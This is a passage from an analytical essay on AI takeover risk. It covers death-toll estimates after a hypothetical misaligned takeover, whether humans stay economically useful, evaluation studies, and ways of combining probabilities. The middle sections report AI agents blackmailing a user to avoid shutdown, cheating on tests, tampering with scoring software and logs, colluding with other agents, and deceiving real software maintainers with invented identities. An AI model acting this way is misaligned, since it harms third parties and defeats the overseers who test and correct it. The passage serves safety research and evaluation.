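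Greenblatt's estimates assume that misaligned systems have already seized effectively all power. He distinguishes three ways people could die during or after the takeover.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No single figure, but about a quarter of people on average | 5% |

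The figures for the takeover apply only if industrial expansion doesn't wipe everyone out. Altogether he puts extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of everyone alive.

For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that a system has at least a small motive to keep people alive. He allows a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The system might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered, or it might be racing against others and unable to agree a truce. It might also never get round to something so unimportant, as people and organisations often don't. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. The chance of survival is a little higher because the system might have a stronger motive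 or might not want rapid expansion.

The same small motive does almost nothing to prevent killing during a takeover. If wiping out most of humanity would raise a system's chance of winning from 90% to 95%, g is 0.05, which is 50,000 times a w of one in a million. This is why Greenblatt expects a great many deaths but thinks extinction unlikely: killing could be worth a lot to a system that hasn't yet won, but sparing the survivors would cost it very little afterwards. ("Unlikely" here still means one chance in four.)

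This conclusion depends heavily on the 85% chance that a powerful system would have at least a small motive to spare humans. One reader of the Redwood Research notes put the chance of even a little concern at no more than 10 to 15%, whether from kindness or because others would reward it. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the chance that a small motive exists and suffices from about 70% to 12%, which makes mass death the normal result of a takeover. Greenblatt also became less optimistic in the later discussion, raising the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35% and putting the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

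Others expect more killing during the takeover. Leaders of human coups usually avoid massacres. Several readers argued that they do so because they want subjects to rule and foreigners to trade with, and that an AI system might want neither. Greenblatt answered that mass killing early could provoke a much stronger response, while a system that gathered control slowly might never need to kill so many people. He also questioned how much killing 90% of people would improve a system's chances if killing 30% had already broken their resistance.

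To support his forecast of either few deaths or extinction, Levin compares a takeover to a plane crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills some passengers and spares others. He also expects defences to hold until they collapse all at once, as when hospitals fill up in an epidemic. The comparison isn't very convincing, since a crash is over in seconds and a takeover could last for years. The Black Death fell between these extremes, killing perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population before it subsided.

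Levin puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89% of people, far above Greenblatt's 50%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Levin's overall forecast is a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny captive remnant, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. Leaving out the 63% and assuming that half of humanity dies in the middle cases gives (29 + 4) / 37, or about 89%. If he calculated it this way, he excluded takeovers that kill fewer than 1% of people, which Greenblatt includes, and some of the gap would come from that difference in definition.

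### While the system still needs people

We can learn little from these estimates about a system that still needs human labour. Yudkowsky once wrote that losing to a superintelligent system might look like everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replies that the system would lose too because, as Richards and colleagues also argued, it would depend on people for its electricity and hardware. Specialised AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step depends on a few key firms, and experienced engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads.

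A system in this position has a negative g, so it would have reason to leave its workers alive even without kindness. It could learn to do their jobs itself, but AI Impacts argues that it would be risking its future unless it tested those skills first, and people would far more easily notice an AI system making semiconductors than lying. Robots with perfect hands wouldn't be enough on their own, since most people have good hands and couldn't make a chip.

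The argument assumes that the system has long-term goals. AI Impacts concedes that a system without such goals might not care about its own survival, though it would also have less reason to seize resources. A commenter on the article complained that it doesn't consider the problem from the system's side and so misses obvious ways to ease it. For instance, a system could stockpile chips and spare parts, or shut down most of its computers and run the rest on solar panels while it built what it lacked.

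Dependence also protects only the people the system depends on. If running the power grid, the chip industry and their suppliers took 500 million people, including farmers and the workers' families, dependence would not protect the other 7.5 billion.

Automation weakens even this protection. AI Impacts expects that a system would have to hide its tests, but companies building robot factories to save money would carry out the same tests openly. As machines take over more of the work, g rises from well below zero to slightly above it. Automation does not raise w, but it lowers k, because people who no longer run anything have less power to resist.

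### Whether people could pay their way

A more hopeful view is that people would always have something to sell. It rests on *comparative advantage*, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In Yudkowsky's illustration, Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45, and each still has 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

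The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive whatever they earn. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes the related point that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains.

Suppose an hour of machine time costs $1 and produces 1,000 parts, while a person makes ten parts in an hour. Nobody will pay the person more than a cent an hour. Both sides still gain from trading at slightly less than that, but sixteen hours' work earns under 16 cents, and if a day's food costs $3, the worker starves. Now suppose machines are so scarce that the same hour of machine time could earn $1,000 doing something else. Each part then costs $1 to make by machine, and the person can earn nearly $10 an hour for the same work. People's wages would therefore depend heavily on how scarce computing power was, and a system turning the solar system into computers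 would make it less scarce.

Food prices could rise because farms would compete with machines for land and sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could produce more value from $77 of sunlight than a superintelligent system could.

Horses are the usual precedent. They could still pull carts after the car arrived, but in most places their work no longer covered the cost of keeping them. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for pleasure, though far fewer than before, and that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one or pay above any particular level. Some jobs may last because customers prefer a human, as in sport or companionship.

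*AGI will not make labor worthless* is optimistic about human wages. It argues that people and AI systems are far from perfect substitutes, so people can specialise, and that new technology can make their work more productive, as it has in the past. It concedes that an adequate wage is a plausible expectation, not a mathematical deduction. It also argues that people will own the AI systems and spend the profits on things other people make. This is reasonable if people control the economy, but after a takeover the AI systems would hold the wealth, and they would have no obvious reason to prefer goods and services provided by humans.

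People might also live on rent or investments instead of wages, but only if the system respected their property, which it could simply take. A commenter on *The Sun is big* argues that it might well not take it, because it would gain only some very ordinary atoms, while people would fight back, existing laws and norms would hinder it, and other powerful systems would learn not to trust it. Another commenter asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out.

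These are claims about k and, like Svarc's comparison with countries, they are strongest in a world with many powerful systems. But they also require those systems to care how the others treat people. European colonial powers fought and bargained with one another for centuries and cared a good deal about what the others thought of them, but this did little to stop them from taking other people's land.

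## What present AI systems do when a harmless method is open

Researchers can give today's AI systems a task that can be completed either harmlessly or harmfully, and count how often the systems choose each method. Such experiments can begin to test the missing premise in the argument from a harmless path, that the system will choose that path. They can't settle the question, because nobody can yet observe a system that could defeat humanity choosing whether to do so.

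### A fair test

The system in the earlier example needs more computers by Friday and can either rent them or break into somebody else's. For a fair test of which it would do, renting has to work. Otherwise the researchers learn only whether the system would rather fail than do harm. Breaking in has to be quicker or easier, so that the system has a reason to do it. The instructions have to forbid the break-in clearly, so that a system that breaks in can't simply have misunderstood. The researchers also have to count every run, including those in which the system rents the computers, because ten break-ins in 20 runs are far more worrying than ten in 20,000.

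Two of the best-known studies fail the first of these conditions.

### When the harmless path is blocked

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tested 12 models on a set of 5,874 simulated tasks in hacking, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which covers such things as a system copying itself or acquiring resources without permission. In each task the model had a safe tool and a forbidden one, and its instructions stated that either would finish the job. To use the safe tool, it first had to gather some information, while the forbidden tool needed none. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the damage it would do. (The tools were only props, so no model did anything dangerous.)

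The model then received up to 12 messages that put it under growing pressure. Increasingly senior people in the story warned it, for example, that a deadline was close, that the company was losing money or that they might replace it. Sehwag and colleagues counted a task as a failure if the model used the forbidden tool even once. They also repeated the tests with an innocent-sounding name for the forbidden tool but left the warnings about it unchanged.

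| Model | Used the forbidden tool, no pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, innocent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

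The average model therefore got through all 12 messages without using the forbidden tool in 53% of tasks, and o3 did so in almost 90%. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly, they answered more than 99% of the time that they were not allowed to use the tool, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the failures. The effect of the innocent name suggests that some models were reacting more to alarming words than to the consequences in the warning.

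The safe tool returned an error every time, with an explanation that the fault lay in the software behind it, so the model had no reason to try to fix it. Sehwag and colleagues designed it this way to see how long each model would resist using the forbidden tool. The model could keep trying the safe tool, give up, or use the forbidden one, but only the forbidden tool would complete the task. Even the 18.6% figure without pressure comes from tasks in which the harmless method was blocked.

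The overall scores don't show how often a model used the forbidden tool before it had seen the safe one fail, which is the figure most relevant to the argument. However, in the tasks they failed, the models had already tried the safe tool about three times on average, so they seem often to have started with the harmless method and abandoned it only when it didn't work.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) has the same limitation. In its most famous scenario, described in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, a model with access to a fictional user's emails learns that he plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic reports, in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), that models from every major provider it tested were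 at least sometimes willing to do harmful things of this kind.

Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that his team designed such scenarios by closing off options until the harmful one was the best that remained. If a model decided to email the chief executive, for example, they added a line to its instructions saying he was on a plane and out of reach. Lynch points out that the model could always have accepted being replaced, which would have been harmless but wouldn't have kept it running. The scenario therefore tested whether a model would give up its goal rather than hurt somebody, and some models wouldn't.

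Lynch's account slightly supports the argument from a harmless path, since his team had to block harmless options that a model might otherwise have taken. But this is only an anecdote, and a count of what the models did before the team blocked those options would be much better evidence.

Both studies still matter, because a harmless path can fail outside the laboratory too, as when the rental company turns the system down.

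### When there is an intended solution

The hacking exercises that AISI regularly sets for new models come closer to a fair test. Each has a defined scope, rules and an intended solution, and the model has to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model takes a shortcut to its goal by going outside the scope or breaking the rules.

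Every model AISI examined cheated some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's monitoring software therefore detected no cheating in about six out of seven of each model's runs. The software may have missed some attempts, so the true rates of cheating could be higher.

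These figures cover very different kinds of behaviour. Some models searched the internet for the answer, which hurts nobody, while others attacked systems outside the exercise. It is also unclear how often the models knew they were doing wrong. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then went ahead.

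These results are also difficult to apply to the argument because an exercise can have an intended solution that a particular model can't find, which leaves that model no harmless option except to admit failure. AISI once set an exercise that was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert by attempting to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. A fairer test would use tasks that the model can reliably solve by the rules, and then offer it a shortcut.

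### When the targets are real

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, with access to the real internet so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

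AISI identified no such action in the other 112 runs (92%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with breaches, out of 43 in which AISI used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one out of 35. AISI identified no breaches in the 44 runs with the other five models, but that is fewer than nine runs per model on average. A model that overstepped in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of completing nine runs without a breach.

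The ten bad runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. Those runs resemble PropensityBench, where the safe tool is broken. But AISI reports that in other runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended. OpenAI (2026) adds that the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol were not required to complete the task.

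OpenAI explains that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but didn't specify how the agents could use the internet. AISI also hadn't told them not to deceive real people. It had not been clear that models trained to behave well would need such instructions.

A clear ban can greatly reduce harmful behaviour. GPT-6 Astra overstepped in 60 of 499 runs (12%) without a ban and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) with one, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. This suggests that much of the bad behaviour comes from unclear limits, which developers can fix. But developers can only forbid a harmful method that someone has thought of, and AISI's staff, whose job is to test models for dangerous behaviour, had not thought of this one.

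In September, AISI reported on another test, this time in simulation. Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach victims through software they trust.

Astra, the newer model, could attack more often than Sol because of inclination, skill or both. It is a much better hacker than Sol, and a better hacker can see ways to attack that a weaker one would miss. It may therefore attack more often without being any more inclined to.

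By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol. Both results can be right, because a model might follow restrictions better than its predecessor did and still do more damage when no restriction applies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident also took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

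OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any of the exercises. They then worked together for days to get the scoring software to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

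The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scoring software worked. The agents wanted a better score, and the company's systems looked useful for getting it. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted this kind of motive. The agents do not seem to have acted out of hostility to the company or to people in general.

The 1,200 agents were only those that used the board, not all the agents OpenAI was running, and once some of them had started on the attack, the others could read about it and join in. The ratio of 700 out of 1,200 is therefore not the chance that an agent will turn to crime. Joining was not inevitable, since one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it.

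The case isn't a fair test of the argument from a harmless path, because nobody set up a working alternative and counted how many agents took it. An agent that couldn't solve an exercise honestly could have reported failure, but that would not have earned it the score. Even a complete set of records might also be unreliable, because according to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed.

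### Why the counts may mislead

One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described AISI's incident as the institute having "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters turned off. That description puts the responsibility on the people who ran the test, and AISI accepts that its own choices made the behaviour possible to some degree.

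AISI had switched off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous activity by a model, so the results overstate the danger from the same model with its classifiers on. But classifiers mainly affect whether a model can carry out a harmful plan, and much less whether it would choose one. The argument from a harmless path is about that choice, so it makes sense to turn the classifiers off.

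Test awareness is a harder problem because it can distort results in both directions. A model that detects a test may behave better, while one that mistakes a real target for an imaginary one may do things to it that it would otherwise refuse to do. OpenAI describes a case where the security company Irregular told models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The target's made-up name happened to match a real website, and a model broke into the site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

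That model was mistaken about the facts, which is worrying for other reasons but doesn't show that it would prefer a harmful path if it knew it was dealing with real people. AISI could not determine when its agents understood that the people they dealt with were real, and calls the evidence mixed. An agent that invents identities to win over a human reviewer has at least planned for the reviewer's reactions, but it could do the same while treating the situation as fiction.

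Lynch told Transformer that his team set out to create a demonstration that was "as shockingly harmful as possible", to educate people about the risks. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model might do, but a poor way to estimate how often it will do it. A 2025 report from AISI, which Transformer also describes, criticised many studies of AI scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. It compared them with 1970s research in which scientists, excited at the prospect of talking to apes, misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

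Reports of real incidents have a similar bias, since companies don't announce the runs in which an agent finished its exercise and stopped. A company can correct for this by searching all its records. Some Claude models had reached the open internet during hacking tests and caused four incidents. Anthropic then searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence that serious cases were rare, although it depends on Claude's ability to recognise them and doesn't rule out a larger number of minor ones. In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation.

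Companies can also report findings selectively in ways that flatter their models. Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra left out independent findings that made the model look less well behaved, although OpenAI included them in the longer system card it published at the same time.

### From breaking rules to killing people

AISI's agents attacked real targets in runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. This refutes the argument from a harmless path if the argument means that a system will always use a harmless method when it has one. The proper solution may have been too hard for the agents, but the argument would still fail, because a harmless path will sometimes be too hard for a future system as well.

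A defender can make the weaker claim that systems usually take the harmless path, and the evidence supports this for present models, at least where the rules are clear. But this gives much less protection when systems have many opportunities to overstep. If an agent oversteps in 0.4% of runs, as Astra did under a clear ban, the chance of at least one breach in 500 independent runs is about 87%. That doesn't matter for most breaches, because people can repair the damage, but it would matter a great deal for one they couldn't undo.

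The opposite inference, from these incidents to a system that kills people, is much weaker. No agent in these incidents tried to injure anybody or take over anything larger than a computer system. Many drivers speed when they are late, but very few would run over a pedestrian to save the same five minutes, so knowing how many drivers speed hardly helps us estimate how many would kill. The agents were also working on limited tasks and had nothing to gain after the exercise ended.

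There is also no clear trend that an assessor could extend to more powerful systems. AISI found no sign that more capable models cheat more often, and thinks the rate depends heavily on how each developer trains its models. Sehwag and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's general ability and its behaviour in their tests. Greater ability could still make each breach more damaging, even if breaches became no more common.

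Good behaviour in tests is also limited evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model will be reliable in other settings. Test and real settings differ most for a system that could take power permanently, because no test can safely give it a real chance to do so.

Researchers could use small harms to learn more about whether a model treats a rule as an absolute prohibition or as a penalty to weigh against the gain. They could keep a harmless method working, steadily increase the benefit of using a forbidden one, and see whether the model's choices change. PropensityBench's results hint that models treat rules as penalties, since most of those tested broke them more often as the pressure rose. But the safe tool didn't work, so the models had no other way to finish the task.

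## Combining the steps into an overall probability

To combine several partial estimates into one probability, an assessor has to split the whole question into parts and multiply. She can list the things that must all go wrong before a catastrophe happens, or the things that could each prevent it. People often get different answers from the two lists, though a perfectly consistent person would not.

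### What has to go wrong

The best-known estimate of the first kind comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Carlsmith gives six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

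| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
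| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The argument from difficulty applies mainly to the fifth premise. Someone who thinks takeover is ten times less likely to succeed than Carlsmith supposed would replace 40% with 4%, and the overall probability would fall to about 0.5%. The argument from a harmless path applies to the third and fourth premises.

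These figures are out of date, because Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He never claimed that the original estimate was very precise. Using low and high values for the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also encouraged readers with other forecasts of AI progress to substitute their own numbers. For instance, assigning 100% to the first two premises and keeping his other numbers gives 9.9%.

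The product leaves out catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith therefore regards his figure as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that happens some other way.

### What could go right

Cappelen and colleagues start from the other end. They describe four *survival stories*, or routes by which humanity survives powerful AI:

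- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds a system powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to one.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some of them do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

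Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where humanity survives if any toss lands heads. Each percentage below is the chance that a story succeeds, given that the stories to its left have failed.

| Assessor | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
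| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The last column is the product of the chances of failure. For the alignment fan, this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

Multiplication magnifies disagreement. The strong optimist is nine times as confident in each story as the pessimist, but the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high. It is easy to misread a ratio like that, and the paper itself describes the optimist as thinking *survival* 6,561 times more likely. The two chances of survival are 99.99% and 34.4%, which differ by a factor of less than three. Another slip concerns a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%. The paper puts the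 resulting chance of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%. (Five stories would give 24%.)

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because a lower estimate requires a lot of confidence. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance to keep the risk at or below 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but whether 75% is too confident depends on evidence about alignment and oversight, which the model doesn't provide.

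The similarity between the moderate optimist's 6.25% and Carlsmith's 5.1% is not reassuring, because the two figures are probabilities of different outcomes. Carlsmith's figure covers misaligned systems that take power by 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years and include terrorists who use AI, but not mere loss of control.

### Keeping the conditions in mind

Each probability in either product must be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that companies deploy power-seeking systems, and a 50% chance that such systems could overpower everybody. Multiplying gives 25%. But if companies have deployed such systems, they have probably been careless or failed to keep up with events, and their defences are probably poor as well. If the chance that the systems could overpower everybody rises to 80% given deployment,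 the correct overall probability is 40%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds a similar problem in the survival stories. People will probably need AI to oversee very powerful AI, and if alignment has failed, they can't trust the overseer. Suppose half of oversight's 50% chance of working comes from methods that need aligned AI. If alignment fails, that chance drops to 25%, and the moderate optimist's risk estimate rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. Grossi then splits oversight three ways, adding methods that depend on a ban, and gets 10.4%.

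Grossi's figures come from treating each kind of oversight as equally likely, a principle he admits is controversial. His assumption that an AI overseer is useless after alignment fails is also too strong, since people might use a weaker, trusted system to monitor a stronger, untrusted one. Cappelen and colleagues had already defined each probability as conditional on the earlier failures, so their formula needs no correction. Grossi does show how easily someone can write down 50% for oversight without picturing a world in which alignment has failed.

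Trying to make one story come true can also make another less likely. In Grossi's example, a frightening accident leads governments to restrict AI, and research loses funding, but somebody builds a powerful system anyway. Researchers then have to oversee it with outdated methods. An assessor estimating the chance that oversight works after a ban fails should therefore consider that the attempted ban may have left the world less prepared.

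### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a common misuse of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps the "multiple-stage fallacy". One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail. Trump got through all of them. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver estimated Trump's chances at the later stages by imagining the candidate as he looked at the start, rather than one who had already won the earlier stages.

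*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes an explanation of why multiplying the probabilities of many stages can give too low a total. People forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages, or adjust it too little. They overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They are also reluctant to assign very high or very low probabilities, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. Six stages at 50% each give 1.6%, and twelve at 80% each give 7%.

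Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death could later be revived. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional and that he could see only one realistic route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he was not a sceptic looking for extra stages. He concedes that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough, and that his first version included so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

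Kaufman defends the method by arguing that businesses routinely use it to predict how many potential customers will complete each step and buy, and that it works much better than guessing the total. But a business can check its estimate for each step against last month's customers. Nobody can do that for the steps to an AI takeover, so there is much less reason to trust the method there.

Carlsmith knew about the fallacy when he wrote his report. In the online discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he points out that refusing to split a claim can hide how many conditions it depends on. He also restated his argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he chose the new figures to be consistent with the old ones.

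Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that number is much too low. His figures for roughly the same three premises are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. The number of steps can't explain the gap between 5% and 77%, because both products have three. Most of the gap comes from the second and third premises, which concern how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power and whether systems that do seek power will succeed.

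The fallacy can exaggerate risk as easily as understate it, because an author can list many things that must all go right for humanity to survive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which several conditions must all hold for a catastrophe, with Soares's, in which any one of several conditions is enough. With six independent conditions, each 50% likely, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6% if all six are required and 98.4% if any one is enough.

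Readers can often spot the problem in a finished estimate. If every figure lies between about 30% and 80%, the author may have been avoiding extremes. If the discussion of the fifth step describes the world as it is today, the author has probably forgotten to assume that the first four steps hold. Readers can also merge two neighbouring steps and estimate the combined step afresh. A large change in the answer shows that the original estimate depended partly on how the argument was split.

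### Bounds from both ends

A list of survival stories may be incomplete. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a "multipolar" world with many superhuman systems, some of them hostile to people. None can seize power because the others would stop it, much as no single human has been able to enslave all the rest. An assessor who overlooks this route to survival will overestimate the chance of destruction. Dung therefore treats the survival-story estimate as an upper bound and the estimate from the traditional method, which misses routes to destruction, as a lower bound. He recommends using both methods.

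The obvious repair is to add a fifth story called "anything else". Dung objects that nobody can estimate the chance of a category without some idea of what is in it. Grossi makes the same objection with numbers. Almost any answer is possible, depending on what one assumes about the category. If "anything else" has a 50% chance of saving humanity, the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the estimate falls to 0.39%.

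Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound and are willing to count multipolar worlds as a fifth story, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list is never complete, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

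That reply depends on experience. Most people have seen dozens of friends miss parties and know the usual excuses, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive superhuman machines. The better defence is that their categories are very broad. "Nobody builds it", "it doesn't want to destroy us" and "something stops it" leave little room for a fourth possibility. Dung anticipates this too, and answers that a broad category helps only if the assessor thought of the particular scenario when choosing the category's probability.

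Cappelen and colleagues are also unsure how reassuring the multipolar scenario is. If friendly and hostile systems bargain, people may keep a decent share of the world's resources, but if the systems fight, people may do much worse. It might be easy for hostile systems to destroy humanity even with friendly ones around, and making a system friendly might leave it weaker than its rivals.

The bounds are useful only if they concern the same outcome over the same period, so Carlsmith's 5.1% can't be used as a lower bound alongside the moderate optimist's upper bound of 6.25%. The probabilities in each product must also be sound. Someone who gives alignment a 90% chance when it deserves 40% will produce an "upper bound" that is far too low, however many survival stories she has forgotten. Dung suggests a good test for such mistakes. If an assessor's routes to destruction add up to 15% but her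 survival stories allow at most a 6% chance of destruction, at least one of her estimates must be wrong.

### Who has to tell the story

People who doubt the danger often ask those who are worried to describe exactly how AI would destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues say that their method instead puts the burden of proof on the doubters, who have to explain how humanity will survive. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes this as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways that humanity could survive, whereas most of the debate starts by assuming survival and looks for ways that AI could destroy us.

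One side defends its default by noting that humanity has survived every technology so far and that many predicted disasters never happened. The other responds that nothing on Earth has ever been more intelligent than people, so past survival may be weak evidence of what will happen when something is.

But a default is only an assumption to use when the arguments don't settle a question. Courts presume innocence because they consider convicting an innocent person worse than freeing a guilty one, not because most defendants are innocent. Suppose nobody has given a convincing account of how AI would kill everyone or of how people would stay in charge. Catastrophe then looks extremely unlikely under one default and almost certain under the other, even though the evidence is the same. Dung seems right to conclude that neither side's view should be presumed true until disproven, and that neither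 side should be confident without strong arguments.

It is reasonable up to a point to ask for a story of how extinction would happen, since failing to find a workable route is some evidence that there isn't one. But adding detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as told, even as it makes the story more convincing. An insurer can judge that a restaurant is more likely to burn down than a library without saying which pan will catch fire. The same problem applies to those who are confident of survival, because a detailed plan for a worldwide ban could fail at any step.

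### Precedents and forecasts

Another approach starts from how often similar events have happened before. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* bases the starting probabilities mentioned earlier on such precedents, known as *reference classes*. Before averaging, its estimates for extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six.

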